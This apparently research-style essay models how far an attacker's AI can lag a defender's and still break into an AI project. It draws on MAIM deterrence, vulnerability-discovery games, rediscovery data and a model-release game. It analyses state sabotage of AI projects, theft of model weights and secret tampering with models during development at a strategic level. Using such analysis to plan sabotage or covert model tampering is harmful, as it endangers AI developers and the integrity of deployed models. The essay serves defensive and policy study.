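# How far behind can an attacker's AI be and still break in? Models and experiments on capability lag in cyber conflict

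## What the question is and what counts as an answer

In a cyber conflict where both sides use AI, capability lag is how far the attacker's AI trails the defender's. The lag matters because the same skills serve both sides. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that governments initiated, notes that a model that can find a flaw in a program helps an attacker break in and helps a defender repair the flaw first. A defender with a much better model and enough time might leave the attacker nothing to use, but if the lead is small or repairs are slow, the better model may protect very little. The question is how large the lag has to be before attacks stop working.

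This question matters most in a contest between two states. The leader has the strongest AI models and the most advanced AI project. The trailing state has weaker models, fears ending up at the leader's mercy, and considers disabling the project by cyberattack while it still can. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney casts the United States as leader and China as rival, but says that the two could swap roles and that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Delaney also treats each country as a single decision-maker. This fits the United States less well than China, because private US companies make many of the key decisions, presumably including how much to spend on security.

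### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its premise

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this situation in 2025 and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state or lose control of the AI, and that rivals could not rely on promises that neither would happen. Rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage any project that seems to be getting close, starting with covert operations and cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centers if those fail. Each side expects this of the other, so both hold back. The name echoes the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, stresses that in MAIM the rival disrupts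 the project before it succeeds instead of waiting to retaliate.

All of this requires that a rival can sabotage the leading project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it currently can, because most AI labs have lax security, data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and chip supply chains are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer would otherwise put into competing. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about the scheme as a whole.

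The premise could hold today and fail later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how a state-backed project might set so many AIs to fixing bugs, largely without human help, that it becomes resistant even to a rival state's top-priority operations. A project is hardened if its defenders have used the leader's own models to search, repair and monitor its software and networks. The cyber part of MAIM stops working if the leader's AI removes flaws faster than the trailing state's AI improves at finding the ones that remain. Deterrence then depends on the threat of missiles, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Partial failure might be enough, if one important rival can no longer break in or if rivals still break in but do too little damage to matter.

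Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security at the main AI projects must be strong enough to keep the models from non-state actors but weak enough that rival states can watch and sabotage each other. An AI that hardens its own project brings security closer to the level at which rivals could no longer do so. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to dangerous AI development.

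### Flaws, fixes and the cost of an attack

A zero-day is a software flaw that the defender does not know of or has no fix for. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that some systems have not yet patched. The difference matters a good deal to an attacker with a weaker model, because the attacker has to discover a zero-day before using it, whereas the published fix for an n-day gives clues to what was wrong.

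Finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until the fix is installed. Remediation time is the time from finding a flaw to installing the fix on the systems that matter, and patch coverage is the share of affected systems that have the fix. Suppose the leader's model finds a flaw on January 1 and the trailing state's model, which is six months behind, will be able to find it on July 1. If remediation takes two months, the fix will have been in place for four months by then. If it takes eight months, the trailing state has two months in which to attack. Even if a project has patched 95% of its machines, an attacker may need only one of the unpatched machines to break in.

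The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop it. The idea comes from the study of land war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, generalize this to other kinds of attack. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S the degree of success. The expected success is then some function of the two investments:

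E[S] = F(A, D)

Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's spending, D, by the smallest attacker spending, A, that achieves a chosen level of success, S\*, against that defender. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If an attacker must spend $3 million to reach S\* against a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is one third. A capability lag makes the attacker's money less productive, which raises the smallest sufficient A and lowers the ratio.

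Two features of this definition carry over to AI. First, success is a matter of degree, so there need not be a single lag at which attacks stop working. Second, the balance is specific to an objective and a pair of opponents. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance is meaningful only for a specific operation between specific adversaries, so it makes no sense to call cyberspace as a whole favorable to attackers. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the balance may matter more than usual between two powerful states because the gap in their resources is comparatively small. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects AI to affect the balance more directly in cyber than in other domains because AI is itself a digital technology.

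### Three ways to state a lag

People most often give the lag in months. For example, CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* relays a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a model with comparable offensive cyber capabilities. Months are a practical unit because the lag can then be compared directly with a remediation time.

Lag can also be measured in model generations. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of when AI companies should release new models, treats progress as a single jump from the previous generation to the new one. The release policy determines which generation each side can use at each point. *Against racing to AGI* similarly uses numbered capability levels. In its example, which is about military dominance in general, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

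The third measure is the difference in scores on a test of hacking or flaw-finding. It comes closest to measuring what an attacker can do, and it can change even when the lag in months stays the same. In an invented test with 100 planted flaws, the leader's newest model finds 10 at the start, and the trailing state's model matches each of the leader's scores exactly six months later.

| Month | Leader's model finds | Trailing state's model finds | Gap in flaws |
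|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 18 | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| 24 | 98 | 95 | 3 |

The lag is six months in every row. Measured in flaws, it quadruples between month 6 and month 12 because the leader's progress sped up, and it nearly vanishes by month 24. The month 24 figure is misleading because the test has almost run out of flaws, so it can no longer distinguish two models that might still differ widely on harder software. A lag measured in generations depends on how often the leader releases models. Six months is one generation if the leader releases a model twice a year, and three if it releases one every two months.

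The lag that matters is between the best model the leader can use for defense and the best model the trailing state can obtain by any route. Instead of relying on its own labs, the trailing state can use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run privately. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers who do this can work entirely offline, outside any oversight. The leader, meanwhile, may defend with models it has not released. Comparing two public products may therefore underestimate what each side can use.

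### What the attacker is trying to achieve

"Breaking in" covers outcomes that vary enormously in difficulty. The easiest is a single intrusion into some machine on the project's network, which might take only one missed flaw or unpatched system. Slayton attributes the successes of cyber offense largely to such simple goals and to poor management by defenders. An attacker with this aim can probably tolerate the largest lag, since it has to get lucky only once against a defender who must protect every system.

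Stealing model weights, the learned parameters that make up a trained model, is harder because the attacker has to reach a well-guarded store and get the contents out. But the attacker has to succeed only once, and success shrinks the lag, so a lag wide enough to be safe could disappear within days. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state that can steal the leader's weights, and has the skill to run and improve them, may never fall far behind in the overall race.

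A brief disruption means spoiling a training run or temporarily disabling a data center. Here the developers' ability to recover matters as much as the attacker's ability to get in. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice interference. He adds that they can restart or go back to the last good version, though they lose some progress.

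MAIM needs more than that, because the sabotage has to keep a project delayed. Delaney counts an attack campaign as effective only if it sets American AI development back by at least six months. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, delayed Iran's program by less than three months, too little to meet Delaney's standard. Slayton also estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran.

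A lasting delay requires repeated sabotage. If each operation sets the project back three weeks, a six-month delay takes about nine of them, and the defenders will try to close each route after its first use. Barnett and Scher ask whether such a campaign is viable at all, since attackers might run out of usable methods as defenses improve. An attacker's AI could therefore be close enough to the defender's for an occasional intrusion but too far behind for a campaign.

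Tampering is hard to place in this ranking. An attacker who secretly alters a model during development, so that it later behaves as the attacker wishes, causes no delay at first but could do far greater harm afterward. Bengio and colleagues say nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice.

AI may not be the main constraint on attacks that cause physical damage. In Slayton's account, the main expense of Stuxnet was intelligence about how the plant ran, much of which engineers carry in their heads and attackers can get only through spies on the ground. If sabotaging a data center is like that, the quality of the trailing state's model would matter less than one might think.

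So a bare number of months is not an answer. An answer names the objective, the lag and the defender's remediation time together.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot stage the real contest, so they use substitutes that each capture part of it. Game theory works out what two opponents would do under stated rules, so it is good at identifying the conditions under which a lag matters, but its numbers depend on those rules. In the game in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the defender can see the attacker's progress, one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, and play ends after one release cycle. Real defenders cannot see their attackers' progress, and the paper acknowledges that assuming they can overstates the defender's strength.

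Growth models and simulations track how attack and defense change over time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), for instance, links the growth of attackers' activity to the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. Such models can show whether successful attacks level off or keep multiplying at given rates, but someone has to supply realistic values for those rates.

Contests pit AI attackers against AI defenders, often on a cyber range, which is a simulated network for attack and defense exercises. A major advantage of contests is that experimenters can set the lag by choosing the models. It is less certain that the results transfer to real networks. Bengio and colleagues report that success at analyzing source code does not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see the code, and that most evaluations test isolated skills rather than a whole attack. Scores can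 be too high if a model has trained on the test's answers, or too low if the testers failed to draw out all it can do. The same cautions apply to measurements of the lag itself, which compare models on common tests but do not show what an attacker could accomplish at the measured lag.

Field cases involve real software and real defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. The paper compares those firms' vulnerability disclosures with those of Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. Public disclosures omit flaws that a state has found and kept secret, and the comparison covers technology companies' products rather than a hardened AI project.

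Strategic argument addresses the questions no dataset covers, such as whether a state would dare to attack and how long the damage would last. It relies heavily on history. *Against racing to AGI* observes that even wars involving the leading cyber powers have seen rather few high-impact cyberattacks. Those wars mostly predate capable AI attackers and defenders.

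## Game theory of finding flaws first: what a lag does in the classic models

Long before AI could search software well, researchers were modeling how attackers and defenders race to find the same flaws. The players in these models differ in how hard or how skillfully they search, so a trailing state is a player with less skill. The models suggest that the size of the lag often matters less than whether the trailing state can find the flaws the leader misses.

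### More searching helps the attacker first

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides search harder. In their model, N is the total number of flaws in the defender's systems, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's search efforts, in units that each find one flaw on average. They make three simplifying assumptions. The two sides' finds are uncorrelated, nobody introduces new flaws during the period, and each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything. As long as neither effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

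E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and the fraction (N − D)/N is the share of them that the defender has missed.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker expects 9 of its 10 to be zero-days, because the defender has missed 90% of the flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker expects 25 zero-days. If each finds 90, it expects 9 again, and if each finds all 100, it expects none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The two sides mostly find different flaws at low effort, which leaves the attacker plenty to use, but the defender misses few of them at high effort.

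The attacker's work also increases steeply as the defender nears finding every flaw. If there are 100 flaws, an attacker must find 2 to expect one zero-day when the defender has found 50, 10 when the defender has found 90, and all 100 when the defender has found 99.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where an army that can cover only half a border leaves gaps and an army twice as large may leave none. They doubt that it holds for missile defense, because if a ship fired enough interceptors to block every path, the interceptors would collide with each other. For software, the pattern depends on the defender being able to find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance would decisively favor defense if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than developers add new ones. They also treat a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender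 finds it, so in their model fixing a flaw takes no time.

Eric Rescorla was more pessimistic in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005). As Garfinkel and Dafoe summarize his argument, an attacker is so unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender that defensive searching barely reduces the attacker's supply of flaws. Their model gives the same result at low effort. If the defender has found 2 flaws out of 100, the attacker keeps 98% of its finds.

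### What a lag is worth when finds are independent

The formula is easier to apply to a lag if it uses shares. Let a be the share of all flaws that the attacker finds and d the share that the defender finds. The expected number of open flaws, which the attacker has found and the defender has not, is then N × a × (1 − d). The table illustrates this with 100 flaws. It assumes that no flaw is easier to find than another and that the two sides find flaws independently.

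| Attacker finds (a) | Defender finds (d) | Expected open flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 5 | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 2 | 87% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 20% | 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

An attacker that goes from finding 90% of flaws to finding 50%, while the defender stays at 90%, loses almost half its open flaws but is still nearly certain to have at least one. The defender gains much more by improving from 90% to 99%, which cuts the open flaws by a factor of ten whatever the attacker's skill.

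The attacker's chance of having even one open flaw falls below 5% only if it finds no more than about one flaw in 20 when the defender finds 99%, or about one in 200 when the defender finds 90%. That is presumably a much larger gap than anyone has in mind when they describe a rival as six months behind.

The result also depends on the number of flaws, and 100 may be far too few. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a count of more than 800 serious problems found in the Chrome browser over three years. With 800 flaws, the 18% in the last row becomes 80%.

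However, an attacker may need more than one open flaw. Stuxnet used four zero-days. If an attack needs any four open flaws, the attacker with 50% against the defender with 90% still has enough 74% of the time, while the attacker in the last row almost never does. So a lag that still allows simple intrusions could prevent complicated ones.

### When the stronger model finds everything the weaker one can

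Everything in the table follows from independent discovery, in which each side's finds are separate draws. The opposite case is nested discovery, in which the stronger model finds every flaw that the weaker one can. If all the flaws were lined up from easiest to hardest, each model would find everything up to some point on the line. Once the fixes are in place, an attacker that finds 50% of the flaws has none left to exploit against a defender that finds 90%.

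The attacker's only chance is to use a flaw between the leader's discovery of it and the installation of the fix. Say that the leader's models become able to find g more flaws each month, that remediation takes R months, and that the trailing state is L months behind. At any moment the trailing state has

g × (R − L)

open flaws, or none if L is at least as long as R. If g is 10 and R is six months, a two-month lag leaves 40 open flaws, a four-month lag leaves 20, and a six-month lag leaves none.

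Under nested discovery, attacks based on finding flaws therefore stop working when the lag reaches the remediation time, but independent discovery has no such cutoff. Suppose the leader fixes flaws at once in the earlier invented test, which has 100 flaws and a constant six-month lag. If finds are independent, the trailing state has 8 open flaws at month 6, 8 at month 12, 3 at month 18 and about 2 at month 24. If they are nested, it has none in any of those months.

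Real searches probably fall between independence and nesting. Let c be the chance that the defender has also found a flaw that the attacker has found. The number of open flaws is then N × a × (1 − c), where c equals d if the searches are independent and 1 if they are nested. Suppose there are 100 flaws, of which the attacker finds 50 and the defender finds 90. Independent searches leave five flaws open, while a c of 98% leaves one. The overlap can also be worse for the defender than independence. If the attacker's 50 flaws included all ten that the defender missed, c would be 80% and ten flaws would be open.

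So the leader is protected by finding a high share of the flaws that the trailing state can find, which may differ from its share of all flaws. It could miss a third of the flaws in its software and still be safe if those were all too hard for its rival to find. But it could also find 99% and still be vulnerable, because a differently trained model can find the kinds of flaws that its own model misses.

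Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) also discuss this overlap, and find that more correlation between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender. They suggest, as a possibility to check against data, that highly optimized tools might produce more correlated finds than people searching ad hoc. The evidence includes about two decades of records for people and, for AI models, cases in which trailing models searched software that stronger ones had already examined.

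### How often people find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate, the rate at which a second party independently finds a known flaw, is the closest thing to a historical measurement of c. Ozment (2005) made an early estimate from Microsoft's security bulletins of 2002 to 2004, in which the company credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the think tank RAND analyze a rare dataset of more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group of researchers they call BUSBY. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. CyberScoop puts the share at 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after its initial discovery, though about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half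 years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rediscovery rates among over 2,600 flaws reported to software makers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had disclosed it.

| Source of flaws | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|
| Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | just under 8% |
| BUSBY exploits, after one year (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 (Herr and colleagues) | 10.8% |
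| Firefox (Herr and colleagues) | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% |
| Whole dataset (Herr and colleagues) | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the Herr paper had a higher overall figure, 15% to 20% within a year according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. The authors lowered it after finding that many apparent duplicates in the Chrome database came from Google's automated testing system or were repeat reports by the same person.

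These studies don't measure quite the same thing. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, note that the choice of time interval can change the collision rate significantly. The RAND study also counts only flaws that became public, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that these aren't exactly what worries critics of government stockpiling. If a rival state found the same flaw and kept quiet, the data would not show it. The only sample from a state's own stockpile is tiny. Herr and colleagues mention five serious flaws in a leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency (NSA), one of which somebody else had already found and used. That would be a collision rate of 20%, but they advise treating it skeptically because nobody knows how typical the leaked flaws were.

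If a rediscovery rate of 6% to 22% is taken at face value, an attacker that had found 50 flaws would still have between 39 and 47 of them after defenders found the rest. Against such defenders, an attacker could be far behind and still break in.

I would not carry those rates over to AI, however, because a low rate can mean two very different things.

People may tend to find different flaws, or they may have searched so little that they rarely found the same ones. If defenders have found 10% of all flaws, independent discovery produces a rediscovery rate of 10%. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the total number of flaws, which nobody does. Ozment fitted several models to flaw reports for the BSD operating system. The two that fitted acceptably implied that the number of undiscovered flaws was falling, but other models that fit might not. If AI lets defenders find most of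 the flaws, rediscovery will rise even without nesting.

People's discoveries of the same flaw also seem to cluster in time. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for three years before two separate teams found it within days of each other. A common cause, such as a new technique or a shift in attention, seems more likely than coincidence. Two AI models built in similar ways might share such causes more often than two people do.

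### Whether to stockpile or disclose

In *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (2010), Moore, Friedman and Procaccia modeled a game between two states that run the same software. A state that finds a flaw either keeps it for an attack or reports it to the software's maker, who immediately fixes it for both states. Neither state knows whether the other has already found the flaw.

A state gains 1 if it alone holds a flaw and loses 1 if only its rival holds it. Each state also loses δ, between 0 and 1, if the flaw is left unfixed, because criminals can use it against the public. The skill gap is represented by p, the chance that the first state finds a given flaw before its rival does, so 0.5 means equal skill. Each state's chance of rediscovering a flaw that the other found first also depends on p. If both stockpile and p is 0.2, the first state ends up as sole holder 4% of the time and its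 rival 64%.

If δ is zero, both states stockpile however unequal they are, since the weaker one might get lucky and loses nothing by trying. When δ is positive, the choice also depends on skill. Rearranging the equilibrium conditions shows that a state facing a stockpiling rival will stockpile too only if δ is at most p/(2 − p). That limit is one third for equal rivals, about 0.14 when a state's p is 0.25, and about 0.05 when it is 0.1. A state that falls behind therefore becomes more likely to disclose what it finds. Both states disclosing is stable only in the extreme case where δ is 1, because otherwise each would rather stockpile if it knew that the other would disclose.

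Moore and colleagues admit that the weaker state's willingness to disclose may not matter much, because that state finds few flaws to disclose. They also assume that nobody can fix a flaw and still use it offensively, because fixes go to everyone. But an AI project may be able to fix its own internal software quietly and leave the same flaw open in its rival's systems. The leader would then be protected from the flaw and still able to use it against the rival.

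In their second game, "cyber hawk," the states attack instead of stockpiling. If both have the same flaw, whichever uses it first gains 1 and the other loses 1. A second number, q, is the chance that a given state attacks first when both have the flaw, so it reflects aggressiveness as well as speed. A state with a q above 0.5 always attacks, no matter how far behind in skill. A state half as skilled as its rival attacks if its q is at least 0.375.

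However, the weaker state may attack even when it expects a loss, because disclosing would be worse. If p is 0.2, q is 0.6 and its rival attacks, it loses 0.54 on average by attacking and 0.64 by disclosing. The game probably makes attacking look too attractive, because it leaves out retaliation and escalation and assumes that every attack succeeds. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a large lead alone would deter a frightened rival from attacking.

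Moore and colleagues also ran both games with a separate rediscovery rate. At 10%, which they consider realistic for Windows flaws, both states attack unless one is both far less skilled and slow to act. Higher rates make defense more attractive, because a flaw that the other side will probably find too is less useful as a weapon.

### When to use a flaw

A trailing state that already holds a zero-day against the leader's project has to decide when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev model that decision for a single attacker, who sees each year how much is at stake and chooses whether to use the exploit or wait. The attacker may lose the exploit to a fix while waiting, or expose it by using it. In their model, an exploit's persistence is the chance that it still works a year later if it isn't used, and its stealth is that chance if it is used.

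The attacker's best policy is to pick a threshold and strike whenever the stakes reach it. Let u be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, w the discount on next year's gains, P the persistence and H the stealth. The exploit is then worth

V = u × G / (1 − wP + u × w × (P − H))

In their main example, a die roll from 1 to 6 sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 1, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher, and the exploit is worth 7.69. If persistence is 0.8, the threshold falls to 3 and the value to 5.77. If persistence is 0.1, the attacker should strike immediately whatever the roll, and the value is 3.66.

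A leader with much better AI would presumably reduce an exploit's persistence, by finding the flaw itself, and its stealth, by noticing when it is used. Lower persistence gives the trailing state a reason to attack sooner, but lower stealth gives it a reason to save the exploit for something important. In the example, both fall and the reason to attack sooner is stronger. A growing lag may therefore make the trailing state's exploits less valuable and also lead it to use them sooner.

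If rediscovery were the only way to lose an exploit, RAND's rate of 5.7% a year would imply a historical persistence of about 0.94, high enough for an attacker to wait before using one. A trailing state that expects the leader's next model to search all the relevant software has to act sooner.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet. They think it had low persistence, because it depended on four zero-days, and good stealth, because it avoided detection for 17 months. The model favors using such a weapon early, and the stakes were also high. They estimate that Stuxnet probably delayed Iran by about six months, at least twice Slayton's figure. The difference matters because six months is Delaney's bar for an effective campaign against American AI.

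Axelrod and Iliev assume that each year's stakes are drawn independently, which fits the race to superintelligence less well. A trailing state would expect the stakes to rise as the leader got closer to superintelligence. It would want to wait for the decisive moment, but its exploits might stop working before then. Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be saving its best exploits. A year without detected attacks therefore wouldn't show that an AI project is secure.

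### Many rounds and stolen exploits

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a conflict between two players over many rounds. A player who knows of a flaw can attack, patch or stockpile, and patching reveals the flaw to the other side. Neither player knows for certain whether the other has found the flaw, but each can estimate the likelihood from the other's known skills, which include finding flaws, installing patches, capturing and reusing incoming attacks, and working out an exploit from a published patch.

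When a model treats discovery as separate from other skills, a large gap in discovery can matter little. In one worked example, one player has an 80% chance of finding the flaw each round and the other has a 1% chance, yet both would disclose it instead of attacking. The stronger player has ten times as much to lose, and its opponent has a 90% chance of capturing an attack and sending it back. Both also finish patching before anyone can build an exploit from the patch.

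Bao and colleagues kept the gap in discovery at 80 to 1 and changed other conditions. When they removed the ability to reuse attacks, both players attacked. When they instead slowed the weaker player's patching from 10 rounds to 20, the stronger player attacked.

A trailing state may have a better chance in the race after disclosure than in the race to find flaws first. Bao and colleagues prove that once one side discloses a flaw, the other's best response is to attack as soon as it has a working exploit and continue until the patching is finished. A model too weak to discover the flaw might still be able to develop an exploit from the patch. Even if the leader finds every flaw first, whether this helps the trailing state depends on how long the leader takes to finish patching.

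In the same work, Bao and colleagues took the unusual step of testing their strategy on real data. The data came from the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defense research agency DARPA ran between fully automated hacking systems. The third-placed team, Shellphish, had attacked and patched as soon as it could. Bao and colleagues estimated the players' skills from the first 15 of the 95 rounds, then recalculated the result with Shellphish following their strategy. Its score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place and within 1,500 points of first.

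Shellphish got no better at finding flaws in this recalculation, so its gain of almost 6% came entirely from better decisions about what to do with them. This suggests that a slightly weaker side can partly compensate through strategy. But the recalculation kept the other teams' original moves, and real opponents would have adapted. Part of the gain also came from withdrawing patches that lost more points through reduced availability than they saved, and the managers of a hardened project might weigh that trade-off very differently.

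Bao and colleagues also found that players are more aggressive in shorter games, because they have fewer later rounds in which to suffer the consequences. A state that expected the AI race to end within a year might behave the same way.

Skill hardly changes in any of these models. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a single round. They suspect that adding more rounds would preserve the basic pattern, but had not explored this in depth. Moore and colleagues fix p, and Axelrod and Iliev fix persistence. Bao and colleagues' notation allows discovery skill to vary from round to round, but their worked examples keep it constant. A lag in months implies that skill changes over time, because a state six months behind will have today's leading capabilities in six months, when the leader will have something better. The release game in *The Oracle's Gambit* is closer to that situation.

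## A game in which the capability gap decides the outcome

The release game in *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Christoph Landolt, Tobias Lorenz, Marta Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz, also works as a model of capability lag. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker keeps the previous generation for W rounds before getting the new one. If a round is a week, W is the lag in weeks. The lag in capability is the difference between the two generations' abilities.

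The AI company moves first and chooses W. If W is zero, both sides get the new model at the same time. The company can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the old model. The defender and the attacker then race to deal with up to three flaws over 48 rounds.

### Two pipelines of unequal length

Each side can attempt one step on one flaw per round. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once the fix ships, an attacker who hasn't found the flaw can still build an exploit through patch diffing, which means comparing the fixed software with the old version and working back from what changed.

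The game describes a model's capability with five success rates: finding a flaw, building an exploit, reverse-engineering a fix, writing a fix and testing it. Each rate is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round. A failed attempt only uses up a round, and shipping a fix always succeeds. A step with success rate κ takes 1/κ rounds on average, so the average time to complete several steps is the sum of their 1/κ terms.

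The attacker's gain in a round is the defender's loss:

damage = d × (1 − patch coverage)

Here d is the damage from an attack when nobody has installed the fix, which Landolt and colleagues set to 1. Patch coverage is zero until the fix ships and then rises by the same amount each round. Suppose installation takes nine rounds, and the attacker starts using its exploit three rounds before coverage begins to rise and keeps attacking every round. It does 3 units of damage before coverage rises and another 4 as the fix spreads. If installation took one round, the total would be 3 instead of 7.

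Backward induction solves the game by starting at the last round and working toward the first. In the last round, an attacker with a working exploit does 1 unit of damage if no fix blocks it. One round earlier, a defender with a tested fix can ship it, which reduces the last round's damage to 8/9 and the total for the two rounds from 2 to about 1.89. Repeating this for every possible situation in every round gives each side's best strategy and the expected damage over the whole game. Both sides move at once, so the best strategy in a round may be a random mix of actions. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of flaws, so the game is limited to three flaws.

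### Where the numbers come from

Landolt and colleagues set a round at seven days. They took the installation time from Edgescan's *2025 Vulnerability Statistics Report*, in which software companies took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw, the shortest time among 14 industries. That gives nine rounds from shipping to full coverage.

Nobody has measured the five success rates directly, so they were estimated by a panel of five expert personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The personas read benchmark results and the documentation for each model, then estimated its chance of completing each step in a round. The procedure adapts the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see an anonymous summary of each other's reasoning and then revise.

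| Model | Find flaw | Build exploit | Reverse-engineer fix | Write fix | Test fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The last step in the model sequence, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, favors the attacker. It nearly doubles the chance of building an exploit but raises the chances of writing and testing a fix by less than a third.

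*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested how far such panels can be trusted. Lorenz and Fritz hid known results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked panels of language models to predict them from the remaining results. For the two strongest panel models, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. This is a reason for extra doubt about the estimate for Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the table.

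The right answer in these tests was a system's success rate on a fixed set of tasks. No benchmark measures the chance of completing one step of real security work in a week, which is a different quantity.

### What happens when both sides advance together

The attack frequency, which measures how often the attacker uses an exploit, is 0.27 when both sides have GPT-4o and 0.34 when both have Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare, calculated by subtracting the damage and a small penalty for each action the defender takes from zero, hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. A welfare of −13 is roughly what the defender would have if an attacker used an exploit against completely unpatched systems for 13 weeks.

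Landolt and colleagues compare this to a Red Queen's race, in which everyone runs faster but nobody gets ahead. They attribute it to the defender's longer pipeline, but average waiting times calculated from their table suggest this is only part of the explanation.

| Model on both sides | Attacker ready | Fix ships | Fix installed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks | 43.7 weeks |
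| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 22.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | 19.2 |

With the two oldest models, the fix ships before the attacker is ready, even though the defender's pipeline is longer. From Opus 4.5 onward, the attacker is ready first because its rates grow faster than the defender's. Installation takes nine weeks whatever the model, so it takes up a growing share of the defender's total time. The period when the attacker is ready and some machines are still exposed lengthens from about 4 weeks with GPT-4o to 12 with Mythos Preview.

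### What a one-generation lag does

To isolate the effect of the gap, Landolt and colleagues kept the defender at Mythos Preview's rates and gradually moved the attacker's rates from that level toward those of Opus 4.6. Between equal models and an attacker a full generation behind, the defender's welfare improved from −13.22 to −9.47 and attack frequency fell from 0.34 to 0.26.

A lag of one generation removes a little over a quarter of the loss. The penalty for the defender's actions can explain little of the rest, since it totals at most 2.4 over the whole game. The sweep ends at a lag of one generation, so the results include no lag at which attacks stop working.

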